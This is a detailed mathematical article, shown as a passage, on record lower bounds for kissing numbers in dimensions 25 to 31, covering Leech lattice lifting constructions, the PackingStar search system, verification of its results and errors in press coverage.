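Every part needs its own lifted subset, so dimension 25 needs one and dimension 31 needs 51. Triangles count twice and pairs once, so the largest subsets should go with the triangles.

### The bounds of 2011

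Cohn and colleagues first gave a lifted subset that needs no computer search. It uses the Nordstrom–Robinson code, a set of 256 binary strings of length 16 in which any two differ in at least six places. Each string becomes a vector with entries 1/4 and −1/4, and any two of these vectors have an inner product of at most (10 − 6)/16 = 1/4. The 32 vectors with a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1 can be added, since their inner product with each of the 256 is 1/4 or −1/4. All 288 vectors belong to the shell of the Barnes–Wall lattice in dimension 16, and the Leech lattice contains a copy of that lattice.

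This subset was enough to beat the 1982 record in all seven dimensions. A computer search then produced a subset of 480 vectors. According to Kallal and colleagues, the search was greedy, going through the shell in some order and keeping each vector compatible with those already chosen. The order matters a great deal, because a random order gives about 238 vectors on average. Linear programming shows that the maximum is at most 850.

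To get further subsets, Cohn and colleagues moved the first one around with symmetries of the Leech lattice. A symmetry preserves all cosines, so it turns a lifted subset S into another one of the same size, but the new subset may overlap those already in use. Some symmetry takes any given shell vector to any other, so a random one is equally likely to send it to each of the 196,560 positions. If U vectors are already in use, the average overlap is

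|S| × U / 196,560,

and at least one symmetry has an overlap no larger than this. Deleting the overlap leaves a usable subset.

For the second subset of 480, the average overlap is 480 × 480 / 196,560, or about 1.17. The subsets consist of opposite pairs, so the overlap is always even, and some symmetry must have an overlap of zero. For the third subset the average is about 2.34, so the argument guarantees only 478 vectors. The guaranteed size keeps falling, to 426 for the 51st subset. In dimension 27, the five subsets have 480, 480, 478, 478 and 476 vectors, and the bound is

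196,560 + 2 × 480 + 2 × 480 + 478 + 478 + 476 = 199,912.

| Dimension | 1982 record | 2011, starting from 288 | 2011, starting from 480 | 2016, starting from 488 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 196,656 | 196,848 | 197,040 | 197,048 |
| 26 | 196,848 | 197,712 | 198,480 | 198,512 |
| 27 | 197,142 | 198,576 | 199,912 | 199,976 |
| 28 | 197,736 | 201,156 | 204,188 | 204,368 |
| 29 | 198,506 | 203,430 | 207,930 | 208,272 |
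| 30 | 200,046 | 210,200 | 219,008 | 219,984 |
| 31 | 202,692 | 217,588 | 230,872 | 232,874 |

The gain over the 1982 record grows from 384 spheres in dimension 25 to 28,180 in dimension 31. In dimension 32 the method gave only 266,544, below the existing record of 276,032. Cohn and colleagues did not expect their seven new bounds to be close to the true values. The upper bounds they used for comparison were larger by a factor of roughly 1.4^d in dimension 24 + d, or about ten in dimension 31.

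### Subsets of 488

Kallal, Kan and Wang began their work in 2015 at PROMYS, a summer mathematics programme for school students, where Henry Cohn proposed the problem and mentored them. They used simulated annealing to look for a larger first subset. Starting from a greedily built subset, their program repeatedly either added a compatible vector or picked one at random for possible removal. Removals were common at first and became rarer as the program lowered a "temperature" setting towards zero. Removing vectors allowed the program to move on from subsets that had no room for another vector but were not the largest possible. To save computing time, it added and removed vectors in opposite pairs. The largest subset it found had 488 vectors.

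They also replaced the averaging argument with a computer search for disjoint subsets. The program applied random symmetries to the 488 vectors until it found a copy that avoided every vector already in use. If it found none, it took the copy with the most vectors left after deleting the overlap. The search produced 51 disjoint subsets, 24 of them with the full 488 vectors.

Dimensions 25 to 30 need at most 24 subsets, so every subset there has 488 vectors and the weights alone determine the bounds:

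- 196,560 + 1 × 488 = 197,048 in dimension 25
- 196,560 + 4 × 488 = 198,512 in dimension 26
- 196,560 + 7 × 488 = 199,976 in dimension 27
- 196,560 + 16 × 488 = 204,368 in dimension 28
- 196,560 + 24 × 488 = 208,272 in dimension 29
- 196,560 + 48 × 488 = 219,984 in dimension 30

Dimension 31 has a weight of 75, and 51 full subsets would give 196,560 + 75 × 488 = 233,160. The actual bound is 232,874, which is 286 lower. The 24 full subsets go with the triangles and contribute 48 × 488 = 23,424. The other 27 subsets go with the opposite pairs, so each of their vectors counts once. They must therefore contain

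232,874 − 196,560 − 23,424 = 12,890

vectors in total, or about 477 each. The vectors of each subset are in data files that accompany the paper.

In the highest dimensions, searching for disjoint subsets raised the bound more than enlarging the first subset did. With the 2011 averaging argument, a first subset of 488 would have raised the bound in dimension 31 by 540, to 231,412. Searching for disjoint subsets added another 1,462. In dimensions 25 and 26, the whole gain came from the larger first subset. Kallal and colleagues also sharpened the averaging argument by making more use of the fact that overlaps are even, but this added at most 16 spheres in any dimension.

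They were surprised to find 24 disjoint subsets of full size. When the program chose the 24th, a random copy would have shared about 28 vectors on average with the earlier ones. They took this as a hint of deeper structure, although their subset of 488 vectors showed no obvious pattern. They suspected that the best subset would be more symmetric. PackingStar later found subsets of 496 vectors and added a small auxiliary configuration in the new dimensions.

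### Better ways to divide the small configuration

The 2016 paper kept the 2011 divisions into triangles and pairs, three of which left room for improvement. Each part has at most three vectors, so a division must have at least a third as many parts as vectors. The weight is therefore at most 8 in dimension 27, 26 in dimension 29 and 84 in dimension 31, while the weights in use were 7, 24 and 75. PackingStar reached the maximum in dimensions 29 and 31.

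The maximum is also possible in dimension 27, where the small configuration is the twelve-vector cuboctahedron. It divides into four triangles:

- (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, −1)
- (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 0)
- (1, 1, 0), (0, −1, −1), (−1, 0, 1)
- (1, 0, −1), (0, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 0)

Every vector of the cuboctahedron appears exactly once. Each vector has squared length 2, and any two in the same row have an inner product of −1, so their cosine is −1/2, as the construction requires. With four of the disjoint subsets of 488 from 2016, the formula gives 196,560 + 8 × 488 = 200,464 spheres. This is 488 more than the bound Kallal and colleagues published for dimension 27. It also exceeds PackingStar's 200,044, because PackingStar kept the old division into two triangles and three pairs in that dimension.

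## How PackingStar searched, and how its results were published and checked

PackingStar fills in a Gram matrix one row at a time, taking cosines from a short list. Ma and colleagues describe this as a cooperative game between two programs. The Filler adds vectors until no more fit. The Corrector then deletes some of them, and the Filler starts again from what is left. The shared goal is to get as many rows as possible, since each row stands for one sphere.

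### Choosing the cosines

The game can't start without a list of cosines, and in most dimensions nobody knows which cosines the best configuration has. Ma and colleagues got their lists from a preliminary search that works with coordinates. In n dimensions, this search takes n − 1 of the vectors already placed and solves for a new unit vector that has a cosine of 1/2 with each of them, so that the new sphere touches those n − 1 spheres. There are at most two solutions, which are mirror images of each other.

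For example, the cuboctahedron vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) in three dimensions each have squared length 2. The two solutions of the same length are (0, 1, 1), which is also in the cuboctahedron, and (4/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is not. The cosine between these two solutions is −1/3, which never occurs in the cuboctahedron. The cosines that occur therefore depend on which solutions the program keeps.

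The program makes its choices by Monte Carlo tree search, which scores each option by the results it has led to so far, plus a bonus if the program has seldom tried it. The result here is the final number of spheres, so over many attempts the search increasingly favours choices that lead to large configurations. The team recorded how often each cosine appeared and continued until the frequencies settled on a small set of cosines. In PackingStar's arrangements in dimension 13, every cosine is a multiple of 1/4.

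Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Ferenc Szöllősi used a similar idea of a cosine set in a 2023 note on five dimensions. The preliminary search requires every new sphere to touch n − 1 others, so it cannot find some arrangements. For instance, it could not produce the icosahedral arrangement of twelve balls, in which the outer balls do not touch one another.

### Adding a vector

To add a vector to a matrix with m rows, the Filler writes m cosines in a new column, copies them into a new row, and puts a 1 on the diagonal. For the first n vectors, it can choose each cosine from the list, as long as the matrix stays positive semidefinite and its rank increases by one with each vector.

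After that, the Filler chooses only the first n entries of each new column. The first n vectors, called the core, are independent, so a vector's cosines with them determine the vector completely. Its cosines with all the other vectors then follow by linear algebra. Let A be the Gram matrix of the core, and let g be the column of n cosines chosen for the new vector. The new vector must pass two tests:

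- gᵀA⁻¹g = 1, which means that it has length 1 and lies in the n-dimensional space
- hᵀA⁻¹g ≤ 1/2 for every old vector outside the core, where h is the column of that vector's cosines with the core

The expression in the second test is the cosine between the new vector and the old one. Some games also require this cosine to come from a fixed list.

The hexagon shows how few choices survive. Suppose that n = 2, the list of cosines is −1, −1/2 and 1/2, and the two core vectors are 60 degrees apart. If the new vector has cosines a and b with them, the first test becomes a² − ab + b² = 3/4. There are nine ways to choose a and b, and these are the values of a² − ab + b²:

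| | b = −1 | b = −1/2 | b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = −1** | 1 | 3/4 | 7/4 |
| **a = −1/2** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **a = 1/2** | 7/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The four choices that pass are the other four corners of the hexagon. Suppose the Filler adds the vector at 120 degrees, whose cosines are −1/2 and 1/2, and then tries the one at 180 degrees, whose cosines are −1 and −1/2. The second formula gives a cosine of 1/2 between them, so the new vector fits.

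In 24 dimensions, with the six cosines of the Leech shell, there are 6²⁴ (about 5 × 10¹⁸) ways to fill in the first 24 entries. The Filler therefore uses tree search as well. Each point in its tree is a partly filled matrix, and each branch leads to a possible next vector. The program stores only the branches it has tried. At each point, it compares the score of the best stored branch with a score for trying a new one, so it can return to a promising branch without first testing all the others.

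When it reaches the end of a stored path, the Filler adds permitted vectors at random until no more fit. A random completion can stop early by chance, so the Filler makes several and keeps the largest.

The revised version of the paper describes a way to drop poor branches sooner. Once the matrix has a full core, the program computes an algebraic label, which is the same for every choice of n independent vectors from the configuration. One part of the label is the determinant of the core, ignoring factors that are squares of rational numbers. In the plane, two vectors 60 degrees apart have determinant 3/4, which is 3 times the square of 1/2. Two perpendicular vectors have determinant 1, which is not 3 times the square of any rational number, so a configuration in the plane with rational cosines cannot contain both kinds of pair.

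The first n vectors thus restrict what can be added later. If matrices with a certain label have repeatedly ended up small, with little variation in size, the Filler abandons any new branch with that label. This step works only for rational cosines. The paper's early account of the method, which came with the records in dimensions 25 to 31, does not include this step.

### Removing vectors

Like the program that Kallal, Kan and Wang used in 2016, the Filler can get stuck at a configuration that is full but not the largest possible. For example, five coins spaced evenly around a central coin are 72 degrees apart. Another coin would need a gap of 120 degrees, so it does not fit, although six coins fit when placed side by side. The only way to fit more is to remove some coins first.

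The Corrector is a neural network with 35.5 million parameters that selects which vectors to remove. Its input is each vector's cosines with the core, which determine all the other cosines. Its twelve attention layers compare every vector with every other, and it outputs a probability of keeping each one. The program then keeps or removes each vector at random according to these probabilities. It always keeps the core, so that the matrix retains its rank and algebraic label. The numbering of the spheres has no geometric meaning, so Ma and colleagues designed the network so that renumbering them doesn't change any sphere's probability.

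The Filler then refills the matrix, again keeping the best of several attempts. The Corrector's reward is proportional to the change in the number of rows. If a matrix had 480 rows before the removal, the reward is positive if it has 488 after refilling and negative if it has only 470. The team trains the network on these rewards with proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the network's choices. After a set number of rounds, the final number of rows becomes the score for the Filler's tree.

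### Starting new games from old ones

When a game ends, the program cuts the finished matrix into blocks. It counts how often each cosine appears in each row and groups the rows that have the same counts. Then it counts again using only the cosines within each group, and continues splitting until all the rows in a group have the same counts.

For example, a configuration might consist of a hexagon of vectors around the equator of a sphere, plus the north and south poles. Each equatorial vector has a cosine of 1/2 with two others, −1/2 with two, −1 with one and 0 with both poles. Each pole has a cosine of 0 with the six equatorial vectors and −1 with the other pole. The program would therefore separate the hexagon, which has rank 2, from the pair of poles, which has rank 1.

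Each block can be the starting matrix for a new game, usually in the dimension given by its rank, so a pattern that appears in one dimension can start a search in another. The groups also help train the Corrector, through an extra training term that rewards similar representations for vectors in the same group.

### What the team supplied

The conclusion of the paper's early version describes PackingStar as trained from scratch "without any human-designed priors". This is hard to reconcile with that version's outline of the system, in which a game can start either from nothing or from known geometry. Every game also needs a dimension, a starting matrix, a list of cosines and any further constraints on the structure. The revised version describes the cycle of games as combining "mathematical bias with algorithmic exploration", which is closer to the procedure it sets out.

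People supplied most of the structure of the records in dimensions 25 to 31. Ma and colleagues list the cosines that occur in their configuration in dimension 25, and all of them follow from the lifting construction of 2011:

| Pair of vectors | Cosines |
|---|---|
| Two unlifted vectors | −1, ±1/2, ±1/4, 0 |
| A lifted vector and an unlifted one | ±√6/6, ±√6/12, 0 |
| Two lifted vectors | −1, ±1/2, ±1/3, ±1/6 |

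The first row contains the cosines of the Leech shell. Multiplying ±1/2, ±1/4 and 0 by √(2/3) gives the second row. Taking 2/3 of a cosine in the lifted subset and adding or subtracting 1/3 gives the third. The lifted subset, which has 496 vectors, is new.

A search for such a subset can stay in 24 dimensions and use only rational cosines. Its matrix would have 496 rows and about 246,000 entries. The matrix for the whole configuration in dimension 25 would have about 197,000 rows and 39 billion entries, far too many for a network that compares every row with every other. The Corrector that Ma and colleagues describe for their reported experiments has 24 inputs per vector, which is consistent with a search in 24 dimensions, the dimension of the Leech lattice.

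According to the list of author contributions, three authors discovered the cosine patterns through numerical simulation. Four explored how configurations in different dimensions are related, and one of the four, Z.M., provided "practical insights and metrics" for lattices and codes, particularly for the construction in dimension 31. Another author worked out the geometric properties of the results. The revised list adds that two authors completed the mathematical analysis in the supplement.

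In the early version, the team thanks Henry Cohn for helping to identify the structures they had discovered and for suggestions that "greatly facilitated" their work on generalized kissing configurations. The revised version has a shorter acknowledgement, which still mentions discussions and suggestions but not help with identifying the structures.

### From the first version to the revision

The paper first appeared in November 2025. The public announcement came on 14 February 2026, according to AcademicJobs' *Kissing Number Breakthrough*. Ma and colleagues later revised the paper substantially and reported 15 improved bounds in the revision. Seven are the kissing number bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, one is the rational record in dimension 13, and seven are for generalized kissing numbers.

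The revised abstract describes all 15 as "strong bounds held for decades". This is true of the rational record in dimension 13 but not of the seven bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, which dated from 2016.

The team's claims about optimality changed the most. The early version lists the lack of optimality proofs as a limitation of PackingStar. The revision describes several of the new configurations as "provably optimal under natural inner products". This means that no larger configuration exists with cosines from the same prescribed list, though a larger one might exist with other cosines.

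The difference can be large even in three dimensions. Suppose the only cosines allowed are 0 and −1. The polynomial used in the linear programming method that settled dimension 24 then only has to be zero or negative at these two values, and f(t) = t² + t is zero at both. Its constant term c₀ in the Gegenbauer expansion is 1/3, and f(1) = 2, so there can be at most 2 ÷ 1/3 = 6 vectors. The six directions along the coordinate axes reach this bound, so they are optimal for the list {0, −1}, but the kissing number in three dimensions is 12.

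A proof of this kind is still useful because it shows that a search with the same list of cosines cannot do better. The proof comes from the mathematical analysis in the supplement, since the game produces only configurations. None of the 15 results determines a new exact value of K(n).

The revision also describes the method in more detail. The early version left most implementation details to "a future version". The revision gives step-by-step algorithms for the search, the network and the training, so other researchers have much more to work from if they want to rebuild the system. It also states the goal more simply, defining the shared reward as the number of rows in the final matrix. Ma and colleagues had first defined it as the sum of the squares of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is the same number because every diagonal entry is 1.

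The tone towards AlphaEvolve also changed. In the early version, Ma and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve could only "optimize" geometry, while PackingStar could truly "create" it. They also argued that searching over coordinates would not work in high dimensions, even with more computing power. The revised supplement calls PackingStar complementary to such systems and describes AlphaEvolve's bound in dimension 11 as "especially relevant".

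The revision also puts less weight on individual records. It presents PackingStar as a way to explore families of different configurations of the same size, and it reports a configuration connected with the Fischer group Fi₂₂, one of the 26 sporadic finite simple groups. The early version already mentioned thousands of variants that matched existing records. These variants help researchers study how configurations are related, but they do not raise any lower bound.

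### Checking that the spheres fit

Readers can check the bounds without running PackingStar or trusting its neural network. The team's public code repository contains all the configurations reported in the revised paper and the code the team used to verify them.

The lifting construction makes the check in dimension 25 fairly small. In the usual coordinates, the vectors of the Leech shell have whole-number entries and squared length 32, so a cosine of 1/4 corresponds to an inner product of 8. A checker only needs to confirm that the 496 lifted vectors are all different, belong to the shell, and have pairwise inner products of at most 8. There are 122,760 pairs, and the arithmetic is exact because it uses only whole numbers. The validity of the whole configuration then follows from the six cases of the lifting construction. Comparing all its vectors directly would involve about 19 billion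 pairs and some irrational cosines.

In the higher dimensions, every lifted subset must pass this test, and the other conditions of the lifting construction need checking too. Any auxiliary vectors must also be at least 60 degrees from every other vector.

No lifting construction shortens the check in dimension 13, but the 1,146 vectors form only 656,085 pairs. All the cosines are multiples of 1/4, so multiplying the Gram matrix by 4 gives a matrix of whole numbers, with 4 on the diagonal and at most 2 elsewhere. A checker who has only this matrix must also confirm that it is positive semidefinite and has rank 13, which is unnecessary if the vectors' 13-dimensional coordinates are available.

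The archived copies of Cohn's tables of kissing number bounds and spherical codes date from early 2024, so neither includes PackingStar's results. Readers who want to compare those results with later ones need the live kissing number table. The table of spherical codes is limited to 1,024 points, so it cannot include the 1,146 vectors in dimension 13 or the larger configurations in dimensions 25 to 31.

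### Errors in press coverage

Some reports described the new lower bounds as solutions. An online summary headed *Chinese scientists push limits of 300-year-old math problem in sphere packing* states that PackingStar computed "optimal sphere packings" in dimensions beyond 24. None of PackingStar's configurations in dimensions 25 to 31 is optimal, because other researchers found larger ones in 2026.

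The same summary gives the kissing number in dimension 24 as 196,950, which is 390 more than the correct number, 196,560. A reader who used the wrong number would calculate that the total in dimension 25 is only about a hundred higher than in dimension 24, when the real difference is 496.

The phrase "sphere packing" is also misleading here, because PackingStar's results do not include a denser packing of space. The sphere packing problem is to find how densely equal spheres can fill all of space, while the kissing problem concerns only the spheres that touch one central sphere. The two problems are related, and the Leech lattice solves both in dimension 24.

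In dimension 13, PackingStar beat only the rational record. The August 2026 bounds on MathWorld still give the older overall record of 1,154. AcademicJobs lists a "significant advancement" in dimension 13 alongside the new lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, which wrongly suggests that PackingStar raised the overall bound in dimension 13 too.

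## The seven new records in dimensions 25 to 31

The table compares the lower bounds that Ma and colleagues report for dimensions 25 to 31 with the 2016 records of Kallal and colleagues.

| Dimension | Record of 2016 | PackingStar | Gain in spheres | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 | 0.03 |
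| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 | 0.07 |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 | 2.35 |

The seven records add 7,422 spheres in total, almost three quarters of them in dimension 31. By a rough estimate from Cohn and colleagues in 2011, the proven upper bounds are about 1.4 times the lower bounds in dimension 25, nearly 4 times in dimension 28 and about 10 times in dimension 31. The gap in dimension 31 is roughly two million spheres, and PackingStar closed about a quarter of one per cent of it.

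### Where the extra spheres come from

All seven configurations use Leech lifting. The copies of the lifted vectors tilt towards a small set of unit vectors in the new dimensions, the lifting directions, which divide into triangles and opposite pairs. Each triangle adds 2 to the weight and each pair adds 1. If every lifted subset has the same size, the total is 196,560 plus the weight times that size.

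PackingStar's configurations differ from those of 2016 in three ways:

- The lifted subsets have 496 vectors instead of 488.
- The lifting directions in dimensions 29 and 31 divide into more triangles, which raises the weight from 24 to 26 and from 75 to 84.
- From dimension 26 upwards, there is an auxiliary configuration, a small set of spheres lying wholly in the new dimensions.

| Dimension | Gain from larger subsets | Gain from more triangles | Auxiliary spheres | Total gain |
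|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 26 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 27 | 56 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
| 28 | 128 | 0 | 24 | 152 |
| 29 | 192 | 992 | 40 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 384 | 0 | 72 | 456 |
| 31 | 886 | 4,464 | 126 | 5,476 |
| All seven | 1,686 | 5,456 | 280 | 7,422 |

In dimension 29, for example, 8 extra vectors at the old weight of 24 add 8 × 24 = 192 spheres. Raising the weight by 2 adds another 2 × 496 = 992, and the auxiliary configuration adds 40. The split between subsets and triangles depends slightly on the order of counting. Counting the triangles first would attribute 2 × 488 = 976 spheres to them and 26 × 8 = 208 to the larger subsets, but the total would be the same.

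The full sum for dimension 31 is

196,560 + 84 × 496 + 126 = 196,560 + 41,664 + 126 = 238,350.

Takhanov and Yun count the same configuration by its parts. The 42 lifted subsets remove 42 × 496 = 20,832 vectors from the shell, leaving 175,728. Three vectors replace each one removed, which adds 62,496, and the auxiliary configuration adds another 126. The 2016 configuration removed more vectors, 24,602, but added fewer, 60,916, because about half of the removed vectors were replaced by only two.

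In dimension 31, larger subsets account for 886 spheres. Kallal and colleagues had only 24 subsets of the full size of 488 vectors, and the other 27 fell short by 286 vectors in total. Filling those gaps adds 286 spheres. Enlarging the subsets from 488 to 496 vectors, with the old weight, adds another 75 × 8 = 600.

Most of the gain in dimension 31 did not need better subsets at all. The new division uses only 42 subsets, so it could have used the 24 full ones from 2016 and the 18 largest of the others. Those 18 contain at least two thirds of the remaining 12,890 vectors, or 8,594. With the auxiliary configuration, the total would have been at least

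196,560 + 2 × (24 × 488 + 8,594) + 126 = 237,298,

which is 4,424 more than the 2016 record.

### Lifted subsets of 496 vectors

Kallal and colleagues thought that subsets larger than their 488-vector one almost certainly existed. PackingStar used its matrix game to search for them, considering only vectors from the Leech shell with pairwise cosines of −1, −1/4, 0 or 1/4. Leech lifting also allows −1/2, so the search was narrower than the construction requires.

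The revised paper describes a route to 496 through smaller configurations. Some are cross-polytopes, which in n dimensions consist of 2n vectors pointing both ways along n perpendicular axes. Another is the 288-vector lifted subset of 2011, which lies in 16 dimensions. PackingStar took such configurations apart and reassembled the blocks inside the Leech shell. Cross-polytopes are convenient blocks because their internal cosines are only −1 and 0, so only a pair of vectors from different blocks can have a cosine above the limit of 1/4.

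The resulting subset consists of 28 cross-polytopes with 16 vectors each, and one with 48:

28 × 16 + 48 = 496.

In the usual whole-number coordinates for the Leech shell, the block of 48 comes from pairing place 1 with place 13, place 2 with place 14, and so on up to places 12 and 24. Each pair of places gives four vectors, with entries 4 or −4 in those two places and zeros elsewhere. Any two of the 48 vectors are either perpendicular or opposite.

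The other 448 vectors form three pieces. The 24 coordinates split into three groups of eight (1 to 8, 9 to 16, and 17 to 24), and all the vectors in a piece are zero throughout the same group, so each piece lies in 16 dimensions. Two of the pieces have 128 vectors each, or eight blocks of 16. The third has 192 vectors, or twelve blocks, and is two thirds of a copy of the 288-vector set from 2011.

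Each of the three pieces is smaller than it could be by itself, so that all three fit together with the block of 48 in the subset of 496. The piece of 192 could have 288 vectors within its own 16 places, and each piece of 128 could have 160.

The subset has at least 64 symmetries that only change the signs of some coordinates. Just eight of those 64 also preserve the whole Leech shell.

The team's repository has a file of six subsets of 496 vectors, which Ma and colleagues tell apart by the pattern of pairs with cosine 1/4. They worked out the coordinates described above for one of the six and do not claim to have found every kind of subset of this size.

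Yang and colleagues checked five of the team's subsets with two separately written programs that use only whole numbers. All five are valid lifted subsets of 496 vectors, and four of them have no vectors in common.

Higher dimensions need more subsets that do not overlap: two in dimension 26, 14 in dimension 29, 24 in dimension 30 and 42 in dimension 31. With 41 subsets already in place, a randomly moved copy of the next one would share about 51 vectors with them on average. In 2016, the average for the 24th subset was only 28.

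Nobody has proved that 496 is the maximum, and the upper bound that Cohn and colleagues obtained by linear programming is 850. In the early version of their paper, Ma and colleagues conjectured from the subset's regular structure that it might be optimal, and that the configuration in dimension 25 might therefore reach the true kissing number. The second conjecture does not follow from the first, because a kissing configuration in dimension 25 does not have to come from Leech lifting with these multipliers. Larger configurations found in 2026 disproved the second conjecture.

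### The auxiliary configuration

An auxiliary vector in dimension 24 + d has the form (0, u), where u is a unit vector in the d new dimensions. It must keep clear of three kinds of vector:

- An unlifted vector (x, 0) is perpendicular to it, so the cosine is 0.
- Another auxiliary vector (0, w) has cosine ⟨u, w⟩ with it, which is at most 1/2 if the vectors u form a kissing configuration in d dimensions.
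- A lifted vector (√(2/3) x, √(1/3) t), where t is a lifting direction, has cosine ⟨u, t⟩/√3 with it.

The last cosine is at most 1/2 exactly when ⟨u, t⟩ is at most √3/2, which means u and t are at least 30 degrees apart. Auxiliary spheres therefore fit if some kissing configuration in the d new dimensions lies at least 30 degrees from every lifting direction. The lifting directions already form a kissing configuration, so a rotated copy of them is an obvious candidate.

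In dimension 26, the lifting directions are the six corners of a hexagon, at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Turning a second hexagon by 30 degrees puts each of its corners exactly 30 degrees from the two nearest lifting directions, so the six auxiliary spheres fit with no room to spare.

The same idea works in dimensions 28 and 30, where the lifting directions divide into hexagons in different planes. A single rotation of the new dimensions turns every hexagon by 30 degrees. (In suitable complex coordinates, it multiplies each coordinate by the complex number of length 1 and angle 30 degrees.) Each rotated vector u is then at least 30 degrees from the six original lifting directions in its plane.

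The directions outside that plane are even further from u. Let t be one of them, and let p be its projection onto the plane. Some corner of the plane's original hexagon lies within 30 degrees of p, so its cosine with t is at least |p| cos 30°. That cosine is also at most 1/2, because the lifting directions form a kissing configuration. Hence |p| is at most 1/√3, or about 0.577, and so is the cosine of t with any unit vector in the plane, including u.

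For dimension 27, Yang and colleagues give an explicit rotation. The lifting directions are the twelve vectors of the cuboctahedron, which have two entries of 1 or −1 and one zero. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees produces four vectors such as (√2, 0, 0) and eight such as (1/√2, 1/√2, 1). The largest inner product between an old and a new vector is 1 + 1/√2, given by pairs such as (1, 0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2, 1). All the vectors have squared length 2, so the cosine is half that inner product, about 0.854, just under the limit of 0.866.

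A similar rotation works in dimension 29, where the 40 lifting directions have two entries of 1 or −1 and three zeros. It turns the first two coordinates by 45 degrees and does the same to the third and fourth. The largest cosine between an old and a new direction is again 0.854. Dividing this by √3 gives about 0.493, which appears in the cosine lists of Ma and colleagues for dimensions 27 and 29.

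The hexagon argument does not cover dimension 31 because the 126 lifting directions there do not divide into hexagons. Takhanov and Yun proved by computer, with rigorous bounds on the rounding error, that 126 auxiliary spheres fit in this dimension. They used their own rotation, for which the largest cosine between a lifted vector and an auxiliary vector is less than 0.4999.

No auxiliary sphere fits in dimension 25 with the usual multipliers, because the only candidates, 1 and −1, are the lifting directions themselves.

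In the other dimensions, the auxiliary configuration is already as large as any known. Its sizes of 6, 12 and 24 are the exact kissing numbers in two, three and four dimensions, and its sizes of 40, 72 and 126 are the best known values in five, six and seven.

Neither earlier team appears to have noticed that these spheres could be added. The theorem of Cohn and colleagues lists only unlifted and lifted vectors, and the formulas in both the 2011 and 2016 papers have no auxiliary term. Cohn and colleagues used the gaps between lifted and unlifted spheres only to show that their configurations were not jammed. Adding an auxiliary configuration would have raised the 2016 records by 6 to 126 spheres in six of the dimensions, without any further search for subsets. PackingStar's records replaced the 2016 values directly, so apparently nobody had reported those extra spheres in the intervening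 nine years.

### Twelve triangles in dimension 29

The 40 lifting directions in dimension 29 give a higher weight when more of them belong to triangles. The 2011 division has eight triangles and eight pairs, for a weight of 24, while PackingStar's has twelve triangles and two pairs, for a weight of 26.

A division of this kind can be written out by hand. Let e₁ to e₅ be the unit vectors along the five axes, so that the 40 directions, before scaling to length 1, are all the vectors ±eᵢ ± eⱼ. These are twelve triangles:

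| | |
|---|---|
| e₁ + e₂, −e₁ + e₃, −e₂ − e₃ | e₁ − e₄, −e₁ + e₅, e₄ − e₅ |
| −e₁ − e₂, e₁ + e₄, e₂ − e₄ | −e₁ − e₄, e₁ − e₅, e₄ + e₅ |
| e₁ + e₃, −e₁ + e₄, −e₃ − e₄ | −e₂ + e₃, e₂ + e₅, −e₃ − e₅ |
| e₂ − e₃, −e₂ − e₄, e₃ + e₄ | e₂ + e₃, −e₂ − e₅, −e₃ + e₅ |
| −e₁ − e₃, e₁ + e₅, e₃ − e₅ | e₂ + e₄, −e₂ + e₅, −e₄ − e₅ |
| e₁ − e₃, −e₁ − e₅, e₃ + e₅ | −e₂ + e₄, e₂ − e₅, −e₄ + e₅ |

The vectors in each triangle add up to zero, and no vector appears twice. The four remaining vectors are e₁ − e₂, e₃ − e₄ and their opposites, which form the two pairs.

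A thirteenth triangle is impossible. It would leave just one vector unused, say one with a nonzero entry in place 1. Sixteen of the 40 vectors have a nonzero entry there, so the triangles would contain the other 15. But each triangle contains either none of these vectors or exactly two, so the total must be even. Even if a thirteenth triangle were possible, it would not increase the weight, because a single leftover vector adds nothing.

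### Forty-two triangles in dimension 31

The 126 lifting directions in dimension 31 form the root system E₇, a highly symmetric set of vectors in seven dimensions. In one choice of coordinates, with all vectors of length 2, it consists of

- 14 vectors with one entry equal to 2 or −2 and zeros elsewhere
- 112 vectors with entries 1 or −1 in four places and zeros elsewhere, where the four places are 1, 4, 6 and 7 or a cyclic shift of these.

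Any two different sets of four places share exactly two places, so two vectors on different sets have an inner product of at most 2. The other pairs also have inner products of at most 2, so the cosine is at most 1/2 for every pair.

The triangles in the 2011 division came from hexagons, each of which splits into a triangle and its opposite. Using all 126 vectors this way would take 21 hexagons, which Ma and colleagues prove is impossible. Their proof uses finite geometry, but the argument is essentially a count of odd and even numbers, which also works in the coordinates above.

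Mark every vector that has four nonzero entries and an even number of minus signs. There are 56 of these, forming 28 opposite pairs. Every triangle contains an odd number of marked vectors, for the following reasons:

- If a triangle has a vector with a single nonzero entry, its other two vectors have equal signs in that place and opposite signs in three others. Together they have three or five minus signs, so exactly one of them is marked.
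- If all three vectors have four nonzero entries, each of the six places involved has one plus and one minus. That makes six minus signs in total, so the number of vectors with an odd number of minus signs is 0 or 2, and the number of marked vectors is 3 or 1.

A hexagon therefore contains an odd number of marked opposite pairs. Twenty-one hexagons would contain an odd number in total, but there are 28 marked pairs, an even number. The best arrangement using hexagons has 20 of them plus three perpendicular pairs, which gives a weight of 2 × 40 + 3 = 83.

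PackingStar found a division into 42 triangles, with a weight of 84. The division doesn't include the opposite of any of its triangles, so it contains no hexagons. Ma and colleagues say they have no geometric explanation for it yet.

At least one division into 42 triangles has a simple description. Start with these six:

- (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, −1)
- (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, −1, 0, −1, −1)
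- (0, 0, 1, 0, −1, −1, 1), (0, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0, −1), (0, −1, 0, −1, 1, 1, 0)
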